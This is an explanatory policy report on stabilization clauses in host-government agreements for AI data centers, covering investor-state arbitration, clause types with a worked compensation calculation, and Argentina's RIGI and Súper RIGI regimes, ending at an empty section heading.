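# Stabilization clauses and host-government agreements in large data-center deals

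## Host-government agreements and why investors want them

A host-government agreement is a contract between a state, or a body acting for it, and an investor that sets the legal terms for one project. Oil, gas and mining companies have long signed such contracts, and governments now offer comparable terms to companies building large AI data centers, which house the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. Many of these agreements contain a stabilization clause, a promise that later changes in law will not apply to the project or that the state will fully compensate the investor if they do. Most governments are still working out what they will require of advanced AI systems, while a data center may run for decades on terms its owner obtained at the start. A stabilization clause signed now could therefore cover AI rules adopted years later.

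*State-investor contracts*, a guide from the London School of Economics, lists "host country agreement", "investment agreement", "production sharing agreement" and "concession contract" as other names for the contract. The public signatory may be a national or regional government, a state-owned company or a body with delegated powers, as Lago, Sarmiento and Nikièma (2026) explain in *Reforming Investment Contracts*, a policy brief for the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The other signatory is usually a project company, which the investor creates to own that one project. Sector ministries often negotiate without the finance or justice ministry, and most contracts stay confidential after signature, so nobody has a full count of them.

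A typical agreement covers taxes, each side's obligations, legal stability and how disputes are settled. Advice written for investors strongly emphasizes stability. One guide on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, recommends that the government indemnify the investor for losses from any "change in law", expropriation, political event or breach, and that the contract define each of these broadly. The definition of "change in law" determines which new rules, rulings or practices trigger the clause, so whether the state must compensate the investor for a future AI testing law can depend on it.

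### How it differs from a law, a permit or a treaty

A host-government agreement is negotiated, and in principle neither side can change it alone. A statute applies to everyone it describes, and the legislature that passed it can repeal it. An authority grants a permit under a statute and can usually vary or withdraw it on the grounds the statute gives. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend and normally creates no enforceable obligation.

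An investment treaty is a contract between states. The investor does not sign it but may claim under it, and its protections are general: no expropriation without compensation, no discrimination against foreigners, and "fair and equitable treatment". *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a note to investors from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, states that "Investment treaties do not freeze a host State's laws." However, tribunals applying the fair-treatment standard consider expectations that the state created through specific commitments, and a signed stability promise is among the most specific commitments a state can make. Some treaties also contain an umbrella clause, under which a state's breach of its contract with an investor may also count as a breach of the treaty.

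Investor-state arbitration gives these promises their force. In it, a private tribunal makes a binding decision on a foreign investor's claim against a state. The state must consent in advance, either in a treaty (Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 in force) or in the contract itself. The investor files its claim, most often under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, and the two sides choose the arbitrators, usually three. The tribunal decides whether the investor and its investment qualify for protection, then whether the state broke its obligations, and then what it owes. Tribunals usually award money and do not normally order a parliament to repeal a law. Courts in every ICSID member state must enforce the sum awarded as if it were a final judgment of their own.

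Contracts are a growing route into this system. Lago and colleagues report that about 15% of the cases ICSID registered between 1973 and 2025 rested on investment contracts, and that the share rose from 6% in 2024 to 21% in 2025. The one-year jump could be noise, though confidential disputes would make the true figure higher. Bowman (2020) argues in *Risk Mitigation in International Petroleum Contracts* that a stabilization clause works best alongside a choice of governing law and an agreement to arbitrate abroad. Without those terms, the state's own courts would judge the promise under law that the state can amend.

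### The layers of a data-center deal

Most large data centers rest on more than one document. The political announcement is the part that reaches the news. In May 2025, for example, President Trump presented agreements under which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would host data centers for the most advanced AI models. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, still qualifies them with "if realized". Such announcements give an investor almost nothing to enforce, because general promotional statements are a weak basis for a claim. A letter of intent comes next and names the partners, the site and the rough size. Stargate Argentina, a campus planned with OpenAI, began with one. Letters of intent usually bind the parties only on side matters such as confidentiality.

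The state first takes on obligations in the site agreements, which cover the land sale or lease, the grid connection and power supply, water rights, and tax. Each agreement binds only the body that signed it, and only on its own subject. A county that grants a tax abatement has promised nothing about a national law on AI testing. Under international law, however, a tribunal may attribute a municipality's acts to the state, so a town's breach can make the national government liable. A host-government agreement, where one exists, has the widest scope because it can cover national legislation in general.

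The project company holds these rights and borrows against them. Quinn Emanuel describes financial models that assume the same tax regime, power access and permissions for ten, fifteen or twenty years, and loan documents that make those assumptions conditions the borrower must meet. Much of the demand for stability therefore comes from lenders.

The last party is the tenant, the company that runs the AI models. This is often a hyperscaler, a company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon that runs cloud and AI computing at very large scale. Its lease is a private contract with the project company or a developer and does not bind the state. In June 2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, with terms of one to 20 years, according to BTW Media. Contracts now specify how landlord and tenant will share the cost of new regulation, according to the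 law firm A&O Shearman's guide *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*. The holder of the stability promise and the operator of the AI system can thus be different companies, and a safety law aimed at the operator may fall outside a promise made to the landlord.

### The obsolescing bargain

The standard account of why investors want more than a friendly statute comes from *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) restates it. Before a company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host government has to offer terms that favor it. Then the company sinks its money into a mine or a pipeline that cannot be moved. As profits go abroad and local firms learn the business, the government asks for higher taxes, a larger share or, at the extreme, the whole asset. This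 erosion of the original terms is the "obsolescing bargain." A stabilization clause lets the investor use its bargaining strength at signing to protect itself later, when it is weaker. A book chapter on the same subject as Bowman's article gives the oil companies' reasons in similar terms: the clause deters governments from hostile acts and brings them back to negotiations when they act anyway.

Quinn Emanuel applies the same reasoning to data centers. A software business can move its staff or workloads, but a campus that depends on one grid node, one water system and one tax arrangement generally cannot. The firm advises investors on such claims and so has an interest in stressing the danger, but the physical constraint is hard to dispute. The investor's strong bargaining position at the start is also hard to dispute. A separate Brookings analysis of American siting deals describes states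 and localities competing in secret while local officials rush through complicated talks on power, permits and incentives.

Hosts have some bargaining power at that stage. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, over 5% of its total value, and that speed of connection matters more to returns than energy prices or tax breaks. A country that can deliver power quickly can therefore offer investors something valuable besides legal promises.

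The historical evidence for Vernon's model is mixed. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, recovered nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. Canada's National Energy Program contradicts the model. By Eden and colleagues' account, the oil multinationals defeated it by enlisting the US government, canceling new investment and moving their rigs out of the country. The model fits manufacturing even less well. Mexico's leverage over foreign carmakers was greatest when they entered the country and shrank as local suppliers came to depend on the carmakers. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, concluded that where technology keeps changing, the original bargain becomes obsolete very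 slowly, and the company's relative power may even grow.

There is little evidence yet from data centers themselves. Singapore stopped new builds in 2019, Dublin stopped new grid connections in 2021, and Illinois announced in 2026 that it would suspend tax incentives for new developments. All three measures affected projects that did not yet exist, whereas Vernon's model predicts that governments will worsen the terms for projects already built. Proposals in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma to cut existing tax credits would fit the model better. Investors tend to cite Spain, which cut the returns of solar plants already built and then faced more than fifty arbitration claims.

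### Short-lived chips and a thirty-year promise

A data center's building, substation and grid link stay where they are, but its chips wear out, or newer ones overtake them, within a few years. Company accounts give a rough measure of how fast, because they spread an asset's cost over its expected useful life. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft put that life at two to six years for servers and network equipment and five to 15 years for buildings. It is extending the useful life of data centers and offices to 25 years from its 2027 financial year, CFO Dive reported. Steel mills and rail tracks, by comparison, depreciated over 40 to 45 years, according to Fortune (2026).

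Companies and analysts disagree about the useful life of servers. Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five in early 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened most of its own to five and a half around the same time. The investor Michael Burry accuses the industry of understating depreciation by some $176 billion over three years. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, replies that companies with different replacement plans can honestly report different lives for the same machine. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that software keeps old hardware productive for longer, and Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, answers that a chip that still works does not prove the accounting right. The dispute hardly matters for a stability promise, because nobody in it defends a useful life anywhere near thirty years, the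 term that Argentina offers to large investments.

If servers are replaced every five or six years, a thirty-year promise covers five or six complete sets. The investor has paid for only the first when it signs and decides later whether to buy each new set, so a host that wants the newest computing has to keep the investor willing to buy it. Eden and colleagues argue that a bargain need not obsolesce when a steady stream of new investment and technology keeps the host dependent. The investor can also move chips elsewhere, as happened with the Canadian oil rigs, though export controls may limit where they can go.

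The owner of the building is in a weaker position. A tenant with a lease of at most 20 years can leave when it ends, but the landlord still owns a very large building and power connection. Vernon's logic therefore applies well to the landlord but poorly to a hyperscaler that leases. A hyperscaler that owns the site has both kinds of asset.

This weakens the case for thirty years of protection. If the purpose is to let investors recover money they have already spent, around six years would cover a set of chips, and 25 would cover even Microsoft's lengthened estimate for a building. Anything longer protects investments the company has not made and can still decline to make. Lenders can fairly reply that an empty hall is worth little, so the building's value depends on permission to refill it on predictable terms. But their own financial models run for ten to twenty years. A clause signed in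 2026 that froze the law for thirty years would apply 2026 rules to the hardware and AI models of 2055.

### What a host might want to add

An AI safety duty is a legal obligation to test, report on, secure, allow inspection of, or halt advanced AI systems or the computing that runs them. For example, a rule could require developers to check a model for dangerous hacking ability before release. Other duties could fall on the data center itself, such as reporting which customer has rented a very large block of chips or stopping a workload when a regulator orders it.

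The closest existing rules concern cybersecurity, and they show how host governments add duties over time. The EU's NIS 2 directive treats data-center operators as "essential" entities, which must register with national cybersecurity agencies and strengthen their risk management. Australia amended its critical-infrastructure law to name data centers. According to A&O Shearman, data centers already count as critical national infrastructure in the UK, and the government has considered bringing them under a new cybersecurity bill.

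A middle power, meaning a state with real economic weight but without the reach of the United States or China, has particular reasons to expect its rules on computing to change. The UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea may all host computing that foreign companies own and use to run models developed elsewhere. Such a host has little influence over a laboratory in California, but it has authority over the building, the power supply and the operator on its own soil, so rules on computing may be the most direct safety rules open to it. It will learn which rules it needs only gradually, as models change, accidents happen and its regulators learn to carry out inspections. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia announced major British investments under the UK–US "tech prosperity deal" while the British rules were still changing. South Korea already restricts foreign computing on security grounds, through a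 cloud certification scheme that effectively keeps foreign providers out of certain government work. Governments that change their rules may also face claims from investors. In Canada, after Ontario halted offshore wind development and cited scientific uncertainty, a tribunal awarded the developer, Windstream, CAD 25.2 million.

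## The kinds of stabilization clause

The cost of a later rule to a host government depends heavily on the kind of stabilization clause it signed. Norton Rose Fulbright, in *Contractual protections available to international investors*, warns that the terms vary widely in what triggers the protection and what the investor then receives. To compare the clauses, suppose a parliament passes a law charging every large data center $10 million a year for 20 years to pay for a new AI inspectorate. One of those data centers has a host-government agreement that predates the law.

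### Four promises and one levy

A freezing clause keeps the law of the signing date in force for the project. Cameron (2020), in *Stabilization Clauses*, quotes a 1975 gas sales contract of the Algerian state company Sonatrach, which made the governing law "Algerian law as in force at the date when this contract is signed." In the strictest version, the state gives up its right to change the law at all. In a milder version, it can still legislate, but the old law continues to govern its dealings with this investor. Under the milder version, this data center would be exempt from the inspectorate levy that every other large data center pays. If the tax office collected the levy anyway, the state would be in breach and would usually owe compensation.

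An intangibility clause bars the state from changing the contract, rather than the law, without the investor's consent. Yemen's 1992 agreement with the oil company Yemen Mayfair could be "altered or amended only by the mutual agreement of the Parties." How far such a clause protects the investor from the levy depends on the rest of the contract. If a schedule lists every tax the project will pay, adding the levy changes the schedule, so the state needs the investor's agreement. If the contract doesn't mention taxes, the levy leaves its text unchanged and the investor has a much weaker complaint. The Yemeni contract partly addressed this problem by also stating that only its own provisions would govern the contractor.

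An economic-equilibrium clause lets new law apply but requires the state to restore the investor's expected returns. Shemberg's *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* (2008) quotes one from a power-plant contract, which entitled the company "to recover fully the costs of complying with the Change in Law." Under such a clause, the data center pays its $10 million like everyone else, and the state returns the same value through cheaper power, lower taxes, a longer contract or cash. Some clauses fix the method in advance, some leave it open, and some only require the two sides to negotiate. Shemberg thought it unclear whether arbitrators would award money under a negotiation-only clause if the state negotiated in good faith and the talks failed.

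A hybrid clause also obliges the state to restore the investor's position, but it lists exemption from the new law as one way to do so. In one joint-venture contract, the parties had to make every effort "to completely or partially release the Joint Venture or the Parties" from unfavorable changes, or otherwise soften their effect. The government could therefore waive a new levy, or collect it and compensate the investor. Exemption is tempting to a ministry with a tight budget because it requires no payment. Waiving a levy still loses revenue, however, and waiving a safety rule leaves a data center that does not follow it.

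Oil contracts often also use what Cameron calls allocation of burden, in which a state-owned company takes on the cost of a change in the law. Under Egypt's model concession, for example, the national oil company pays the foreign investor's income tax. A data-center deal could do the same if a state-owned utility or fund were a partner in the project. One contract can combine several of these mechanisms. The American oil company Anadarko's 1989 agreement with Sonatrach contains a freezing clause, a renegotiation clause and an allocation of burden. Cameron suggests that drafters do this on purpose, so that if one mechanism does not suit a dispute, another may. To know what it has promised, a government therefore has to read the whole contract, including the parts on tax and on its state-owned companies.

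### The working parts of a clause

Two freezing clauses can differ more from each other than either does from an economic-equilibrium clause. The most important detail is which laws the clause covers. Shemberg calls a clause "full" if it covers all law and "limited" if it covers only some, often just tax and customs. The clause in a 2005 African mining concession in her sample covered all law, expressly including labor and social rules, until a 2006 renegotiation limited it to fiscal matters. Tribunals can read a tax-only clause narrowly. In *Bogdanov v. Moldova*, which Cameron cites, environmental charges fell outside a fiscal stabilization clause. An investor with such a clause would have to show that the inspectorate levy is a tax and not a regulatory fee.

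A narrow definition of change in law covers only formal acts such as statutes and decrees. A broader one includes new interpretations of old law, and some clauses also cover a change in economic circumstances, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *International investment regimes, Part 2*. Shemberg's power-plant contract also counted as a change in law any material new condition an authority attached when renewing a permit.

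The arbitration over Nigeria's Erha oil field involved a clause of the broader kind. The clause protected subsidiaries of Esso and Shell if a government department or agency changed law or policy, the change had a material adverse effect on the companies, and the parties did not agree on a remedy within 90 days. A majority of the tribunal found that these conditions were met after the tax authority changed how it assessed an existing petroleum tax. Nigerian courts later set the award aside, and an appeal court that restored parts of it held that the companies had in effect waived the stabilization argument. Even so, under similar wording an AI regulator could trigger a clause by reinterpreting its existing powers, without a vote in parliament.

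A stabilization clause also needs a date from which to count changes in law. For one power project, the baseline was the law in force five banking days before the authority received the bidders' proposal. A Latin American power company that renewed its contract in the 2000s kept the environmental baseline of its 1990s contract, so the state owed compensation for environmental rules that were already in force when it signed the renewal. Some clauses cover only changes that were unforeseeable at signing, while two in Shemberg's sample extended to laws that the legislature had passed but not yet brought into force. If a host government signs a data-center deal while its AI bill is still in draft, the wording on foreseeable law may decide which side pays the cost of complying with the bill.

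Many contracts add a cost threshold, so that small changes do not set off a claim. Suppose the threshold is $5 million a year. The state owes the full $10 million for the levy if the threshold acts as a trigger, but only the $5 million above it if it acts as a deductible. Shemberg found thresholds in nearly 35% of the limited economic-equilibrium clauses, counting both signed contracts and government models, but she could not compare the amounts.

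A stabilization clause can protect parties that did not sign the contract. A late-1990s contract for a metal smelter extended its freeze to the project's investors, financiers, employees, contractors and subcontractors. If a data-center agreement included tenants among the protected parties, a promise made to the landlord would also cover the hyperscaler that runs AI models in the building. The smelter contract runs for 50 years, with another 50 at the investor's option, while most contracts in the sample run for ten to 25 years or somewhat longer.

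Cameron describes "asymmetric" clauses, which protect the investor from harmful changes in law but let it benefit from favorable ones. He cites Daniel and Sunley, who were then officials at the International Monetary Fund, on how these clauses can undermine tax reform. If a government cuts its tax rate and closes exemptions to make up the lost revenue, the protected company gets the lower rate and keeps its exemptions, so the reform loses money on the largest taxpayers. By contrast, more than a quarter of the economic-equilibrium clauses Shemberg examined worked both ways, so the state shared the gain when a new law lowered the project's costs.

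Remedies range from full repayment to almost nothing. One Latin American transport contract allowed adjustments only if a new law was both onerous and highly unusual by international standards, stopped the company from carrying on a significant part of its business, and left it unable to meet its senior debt. Even then, the state had to provide only enough to cover the debt payments. This protects lenders and costs the state far less than a promise to preserve profits would. Nearly 37% of the economic-equilibrium clauses, including those in model contracts, also required the investor to minimize the cost of complying.

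About 97% of the economic-equilibrium clauses set out an informal process or a duty to negotiate before either side could start formal proceedings, and 28% of those let an independent expert or a regulator check the investor's figures. One rail contract from a richer country had the regulator decide, law by law, what share each side would pay. Arbitrators usually make the final decision, and they can do more than award damages. The Erha tribunal, for example, ordered changes to the contract so that future profits would compensate the companies. Shemberg found no thresholds, duties to limit costs or expert checks in any freezing or hybrid clause.

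### What the levy costs the state

If an economic-equilibrium clause promises full restoration, the state's debt is the present value of the cash flow that the project loses to the new law. For each year, take the cash the project would have earned under the old law and subtract what it earns under the new one. Call the difference L, with a subscript for the year. Money due later is worth less than money today, so divide each year's loss by a discount factor based on a rate r, roughly the return that investors demand for a project with this much risk. Over n years the compensation C is:

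C = L₁/(1 + r) + L₂/(1 + r)² + … + Lₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

When the loss is the same every year, the sum shortens to:

C = L × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r

For the inspectorate levy, L is $10 million, n is 20 and r is 10%. Since 1.1 to the power of −20 is about 0.149, the bracket comes to 0.851. Dividing by 0.1 and multiplying by $10 million gives a present value of about $85 million. The company will pay $200 million in total, but the first payment is worth $9.1 million today and the twentieth only $1.5 million.

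The same levy costs $115 million at a discount rate of 6% and $75 million at 12%, so if the contract does not fix the rate, the parties could dispute a difference of $40 million. If the company can deduct the levy from profits taxed at 25%, it loses only $7.5 million a year, and the compensation falls to about $64 million.

Instead of paying a lump sum, the state can repay $10 million each year as the levy falls due, which has the same present value. The repayment then cancels the levy, and the inspectorate gets nothing from this data center. A rule that made the company spend $10 million a year on its own testing and monitoring would require the same compensation, but the state would have no levy revenue to offset it. For a host with a full economic-equilibrium clause, a safety duty is therefore more expensive than a levy of the same size.

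Extending the contract restores little of the investor's loss, although Shemberg suggests that it would interfere less with new laws than cash payments do. Suppose the project clears $50 million a year after paying the levy. An extra year at the end, year 21, is worth about $6.8 million today. Even a permanent extension would be worth only about $74 million, less than the $85 million loss, so an investor entitled to full restoration would be right to refuse it.

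The levy is also an easy case, because the law sets the annual loss. If a regulator instead ordered a data center to suspend a customer's work for a month, each side would have to forecast what the project would otherwise have earned, and in later years that income comes from servers that nobody has bought yet.

### Shemberg's comparison of richer and poorer states

Shemberg's study was probably the first to compare stabilization clauses across many industries and regions. She wrote it for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, and for John Ruggie, then the UN Special Representative on business and human rights. Her sample was 76 signed contracts, nearly all from the 1990s and 2000s, and 12 model contracts that governments use as a starting point for negotiation. Most of the material came from international law firms, with a little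 from a lender and some non-governmental organizations. To protect confidentiality, the firms sent only the relevant clauses with the region, industry and decade, so she usually did not know which project a clause came from.

Shemberg sorted each contract by type of clause and by whether the clause covered all law or only some. She also recorded whether it mentioned social or environmental law and whether it had features such as a cost threshold. She coded everything herself without a formal reliability check, reasoning that the sorting was straightforward once she had fixed the categories. She compared OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, with all other countries, but placed Turkey, an OECD member, in the second group. The 73 contracts with a clause divided as follows.

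| Type of clause | OECD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Full freezing | 0 | 6 |
| Limited freezing | 0 | 6 |
| Full economic-equilibrium | 2 | 25 |
| Limited economic-equilibrium | 6 | 22 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 6 |

The difference in content was larger than the difference in these numbers. In OECD countries, investors generally had to obey every new law and bear the cost of laws that applied to everyone. The state compensated them mainly for discriminatory laws, and often not for those if they concerned safety or security. Outside the OECD, only two of the 22 limited clauses restricted protection to discriminatory or arbitrary acts. Many of the others covered ordinary legislation, such as labor and environmental laws.

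All five OECD models came from the UK government, which wrote them for private companies that build and run public facilities. Under the general model, the investor complies with all new laws, limits the resulting costs and absorbs the cost of any law that was foreseeable at signing, including one that existed only as a draft or proposal. For laws aimed at a particular industry, the two sides could split the cost in shares that depended on how large it was. Under terms like these, the investor in a British data center would probably pay at least part of the inspectorate levy.

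The comparison includes only eight OECD contracts, none of them from oil, gas or mining. Five of the six full freezing clauses came from mining, so industry may explain part of the gap. But the gap remains without the freezing clauses. A quarter of the economic-equilibrium clauses in OECD countries covered all new law, compared with just over half elsewhere, and both groups included road and rail projects. Howard Mann, in IISD's *Stabilization in investment contracts*, describes stabilization provisions as rarely used in most developed countries. This is consistent with Shemberg's table only if the narrow OECD clauses, which mostly guard against discrimination, do not count as stabilization.

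Shemberg compared the clauses with Moody's credit ratings to test whether investors demand more protection where they see more risk. The ratings fit this explanation only at the extremes. The OECD countries had the best ratings and the narrowest clauses. Freezing was most common in sub-Saharan Africa, where Moody's had rated only one of the countries in the study, and where the Democratic Republic of Congo and Liberia had signed full freezing clauses soon after civil wars. Between these extremes, the ratings explained little. Lawyers she interviewed also mentioned skill and training in drafting as factors.

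Robert Howse, in IISD's *Freezing government policy*, describes Shemberg's hope that stronger negotiators, better-informed citizens and pressure on companies would help poorer states get more balanced clauses. Negotiating skill may help less when a government believes it has to outbid its neighbors, as many now do for data centers. Shemberg's evidence is also limited to the wording of the clauses, and she did not try to document cases in which an investor had used one to avoid a new law.

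### From freezing toward compensation

Specialists broadly agree that practice has moved from freezing clauses toward economic-equilibrium clauses. Cameron traces this observation to a 1996 article by Thomas Waelde and George Ndi, who found that energy companies no longer thought it worthwhile to forbid a state to legislate and instead wrote contracts that shifted the financial effect of new laws. IISD's *Stabilization Clauses* refers to several later reports of the same shift. Most of the practitioners Shemberg interviewed considered freezing clauses outdated, partly because many countries' laws bar the government from promising never to legislate. Yet 12 of the 76 contracts she studied contained a freezing clause, and most of those were less than ten years old.

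Cameron explains that mismatch better. He argues that drafters added new mechanisms without giving up the old ones, as the Anadarko contract illustrates, and he notes that several states still offer freezing terms. Events may have encouraged investors to keep asking for them. In *The pursuit of stability in international energy investment contracts*, Maniruzzaman compares government interference in Venezuela, Bolivia and Ecuador, as energy prices rose, to the nationalizations of the 1970s. Cameron could draw on many more published contracts than earlier writers, but he gives examples rather than percentages, so his article cannot show how common freezing clauses are today.

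For a host government, the shift to economic-equilibrium clauses matters less than the labels suggest. Maniruzzaman's *Drafting Stabilisation Clauses in International Energy Contracts* (2007) describes the main purpose of all stabilization clauses as tying the state's hands during the project. Waelde and Ndi remarked that renegotiation clauses, which once let governments reopen a deal, had come to work like the older stabilization clauses. Some academic work, such as *Stabilisation clauses and the pursuit of certainty and predictability*, argues that economic-equilibrium clauses best balance the interests of both sides, but that balance depends on thresholds and limits. Under a full clause without them, the state can still pass the inspectorate law but must pay $85 million for applying it to one data center.

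Cotula's *Regulatory takings, stabilization clauses and sustainable development* (2008) compares these clauses with the rules on regulatory takings, under which a state may owe compensation when regulation amounts to expropriation. Regulation usually counts as a taking only if the investor loses most of the value or control of its investment. A levy of $10 million a year on a profitable data center would fall far short of that, but under a full economic-equilibrium clause the state would owe compensation for the whole levy.

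Some states have also moved the promise from contracts into statutes. *The Legislative Stabilization Clause* (Wong and Ali 2023) describes this as a recent reworking of the contract clause by host states that hope to attract foreign investment. An early example is Kazakhstan's 1994 law, since repealed, which let foreign investors keep the legal conditions of their investment for ten years and enforce that right in international arbitration. Cameron considers such promises weaker than a contract, because they address all investors in general terms and are worth much less without a right to arbitrate abroad. However, a single statute can give every qualifying data center the same protection without site-by-site negotiation.

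### Neighboring promises

A tax holiday excuses a project from certain taxes for a set period. On its own, it does not stop parliament from ending the holiday early or introducing a new tax. The smelter contract exempted the company from nearly every tax in return for a royalty of 1% of turnover. Separately, the government promised not to apply new taxes or other new rules to the project. Only the second promise would have protected the smelter from something like the inspectorate levy.

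A grandfathering rule is a provision in a new law that exempts projects already under way. The legislature chooses whether to include it, and a later legislature can remove it. Parliament might decide to exempt existing data centers from a new levy, but their owners could not demand the exemption. A legislative stabilization clause differs because the legislature makes its promise before it knows what the new law will be.

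Force majeure clauses excuse a party that cannot perform its obligations because of an event outside its control, such as a war or a flood. Some contracts count acts of government as such events. The party normally gets more time or is released from its duties, but receives no compensation. A levy would rarely qualify, because it makes a data center less profitable but does not prevent it from operating.

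The most confusion comes from commercial contracts between private companies, which often have "change in law" clauses too. A data-center lease, for instance, may let the landlord pass the $10 million levy on to its tenant. Such a clause only divides a cost between two companies. But the landlord may also hold an economic-equilibrium promise from the state. Unless that promise requires the landlord to deduct what the tenant pays, the landlord could recover the same levy twice.

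## Argentina's thirty-year guarantee for large investments

Argentina puts its stability promise in a statute, so a data-center company can get it by applying and meeting set conditions. The regime, known by its Spanish initials RIGI ("incentive regime for large investments"), is Title VII (Articles 164 to 228) of Congreso de la Nación Argentina's *Ley Nº 27.742* (2024), President Javier Milei's first big reform package. A newer bill, nicknamed Súper RIGI, would offer better terms to industries that Argentina does not yet have, and Milei's economy minister has linked it directly to AI.

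RIGI is open to eight sectors: forestry, tourism, infrastructure, mining, technology, steel, energy, and oil and gas. A project must normally invest at least $200 million, and a data center would most naturally enter under technology. The investor creates a company that may own only that project, and the company applies to the economy ministry, where a committee reviews the plan. Each application needs a technical report from the part of government with expertise in the activity, recommending approval or rejection, according to the Argentine foreign ministry's English summary of the implementing rules (Cancillería, 2024). Article 168 gave companies two years from July 8, 2024 to join (Poder Ejecutivo, *Decreto 105*).

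Article 201 protects a company's incentives from harsher tax, customs or currency rules for 30 years from the day it joins the regime, even if Congress repeals the regime. The term can reach 40 years for some projects (Cancillería, 2024). To reassure foreign investors, Congress also wrote into the law many procedures that a government would usually set by decree (Cancillería, 2024). A later president therefore cannot change them alone. Disputes go to international arbitration under Article 221 if 60 days of talks fail.

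Each province decides whether to take part. Río Negro, in Patagonia, joined on July 12, 2024, four days after the national law appeared in the official gazette. Its two-article statute, *Ley Nº 5724* (Legislatura de la Provincia de Río Negro, 2024), accepts the national terms and attaches them as an annex.

### Better terms for new industries

The government sent the Súper RIGI bill to Congress on May 22, 2026. Three committees of the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, approved a revised text on June 17. *Orden del Día Nº 149* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2026) contains the full text and the opposition's objections. The Chamber passed the bill later that month. Unless stated otherwise, article numbers below refer to the committee text.

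To qualify, a project must invest at least $1 billion, including 20% of that minimum in the first two years (Article 12). Land and buildings count for no more than 15% of the minimum, while research spending counts double up to a limit. Under Article 4, the activity must not yet exist in Argentina, except as an experiment or pilot. The definition expressly includes services linked to "strategic" digital infrastructure. Argentina already has ordinary data centers, so whether a very large AI campus counts as new would depend on criteria that the government has yet to write.

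| | RIGI | Súper RIGI (June 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | $200 million as a rule | $1 billion |
| Tax on company profits | 25% | 15% |
| Export duties on the project's goods | Exempt after three years | Exempt from the start |
| Employer social-security contributions | General rates | 10% for new hires |
| Laws held stable | Tax, customs, currency | Tax, customs, currency, social security |
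| Length of the promise | 30 years, up to 40 for some projects | 30 years |

The export exemption would do little for a data center, since it covers goods and a data center sells services. The faster tax write-off for equipment is worth more. Article 35 would let the company write off servers in as little as two years, compared with the five or six years that cloud companies use in their own accounts, and this would apply to every set of chips it buys after joining. The import-duty exemption in Article 53 is narrower, covering only equipment in the approved plan for bringing the project into service. The company would pay duty on replacement chips, though Article 83 caps it at the rate in force when the company joined. Article 29 also forbids expanding an approved project, but the text does not specify whether replacing old chips with far more powerful ones would count as an expansion.

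The government would have little freedom to turn an applicant away. The authority in charge has 90 working days to decide, and the decision "shall not be discretionary." Article 20 lists the permitted grounds for refusal, such as too small an investment or serious harm to the surrounding area. The list does not include national security or how the computing will be used. However, Article 12 allows the implementing rules to add conditions for joining and staying in the regime. Article 55 also exempts trade restrictions that the government wrote into a project's approval. In that respect, the approval could work like a short host-government agreement, although most of its terms would come from the statute.

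Article 114 would improve on the usual secrecy of investment contracts by creating a free public register of applications, approved projects, their owners' commitments and any penalties. Companies could ask to keep sensitive information out of the register.

According to the opposition's report, the official responsible for energy and mining told the committees on June 3, 2026, that the government did not know which projects would apply. The next day the *Financial Times* published an opinion piece by Milei, "Argentina invites AI to free itself," in which he promised to keep AI unregulated. His economy minister, Luis Caputo, shared it and wrote that Súper RIGI could help put Argentina at the forefront of the industry. A company that joined Súper RIGI in 2027 would keep its terms until 2057, under governments that may take a very different view of AI.

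### Which laws the promise covers

Argentine press accounts of the bill contradict each other on its scope. *La Libertad Avanza maquilló el dictamen del Súper RIGI*, in El Destape, an outlet hostile to the government, reports that for 30 years Congress could not change any tax, currency, economic or environmental law in ways that reduce a project's profits. Impacto Castex's *El Senado dictaminó el Súper RIGI y modificó el proyecto* repeats the claim. Río Negro's *Ley de Cabotaje y Súper RIGI* (2026), a neutral summary, lists tax, customs, currency and "regulatory" stability.

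Article 75 covers tax, customs, social-security and currency law, and it protects the incentives that the bill grants in those fields. It does not support the broad reading, because it does not mention environmental or economic law and has no general test of whether a new law reduces profits. Article 17 also preserves environmental duties. It requires applicants to submit a study of the project's effect on water, energy and other local resources, and that study does not replace the environmental permits that national, provincial or municipal law requires.

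The confusion over "regulatory" stability predates this bill. The foreign ministry's 2024 summary of RIGI also lists regulatory stability as a fourth field, as does an Argentine university article, *Régimen de Incentivo para Grandes Inversiones* (2024). A likely reason is that both regimes limit some regulation outside their stability articles.

Those limits are considerable in the Súper RIGI text, and the critics have a better case here. Article 55, which is mainly about imports and exports, bars economic restrictions on the company that the bill does not provide for. Article 56 bars regulation that would limit the supply, transport or processing of inputs for the project's exports, including rules that give domestic users priority. If a drought cut hydroelectric output, a rule that put households first might not apply to a data center that sells most of its computing abroad, if electricity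 counts as an input. Article 56 also treats import licenses and import-monitoring systems as restrictions when they require government approval, which could complicate a later scheme for tracking AI chips if a tribunal regarded the scheme as economic.

Under Article 2, a project can receive the incentives only where the province, and the municipality where relevant, has accepted the whole regime. Any provincial or municipal rule that then restricts or obstructs a right granted by the bill is void. Article 2 also preserves the legitimate exercise of local powers, and Article 17 keeps local permits, so the opposition goes too far when it argues in its report that the regime empties provinces of their power over land use and the environment. Still, a province that tightened its rules on an existing data center would have to expect a dispute over whether it was exercising its powers or obstructing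 the company's rights.

The bill does not freeze environmental law, and the claim that it freezes economic law is partly right. A national law on AI testing or incident reporting falls outside the four fields in Article 75. These conclusions are based on the June text and depend on the final wording of Articles 55, 56 and 75. The Senate changes that the press has reported concern other subjects.

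### When a worse rule arrives

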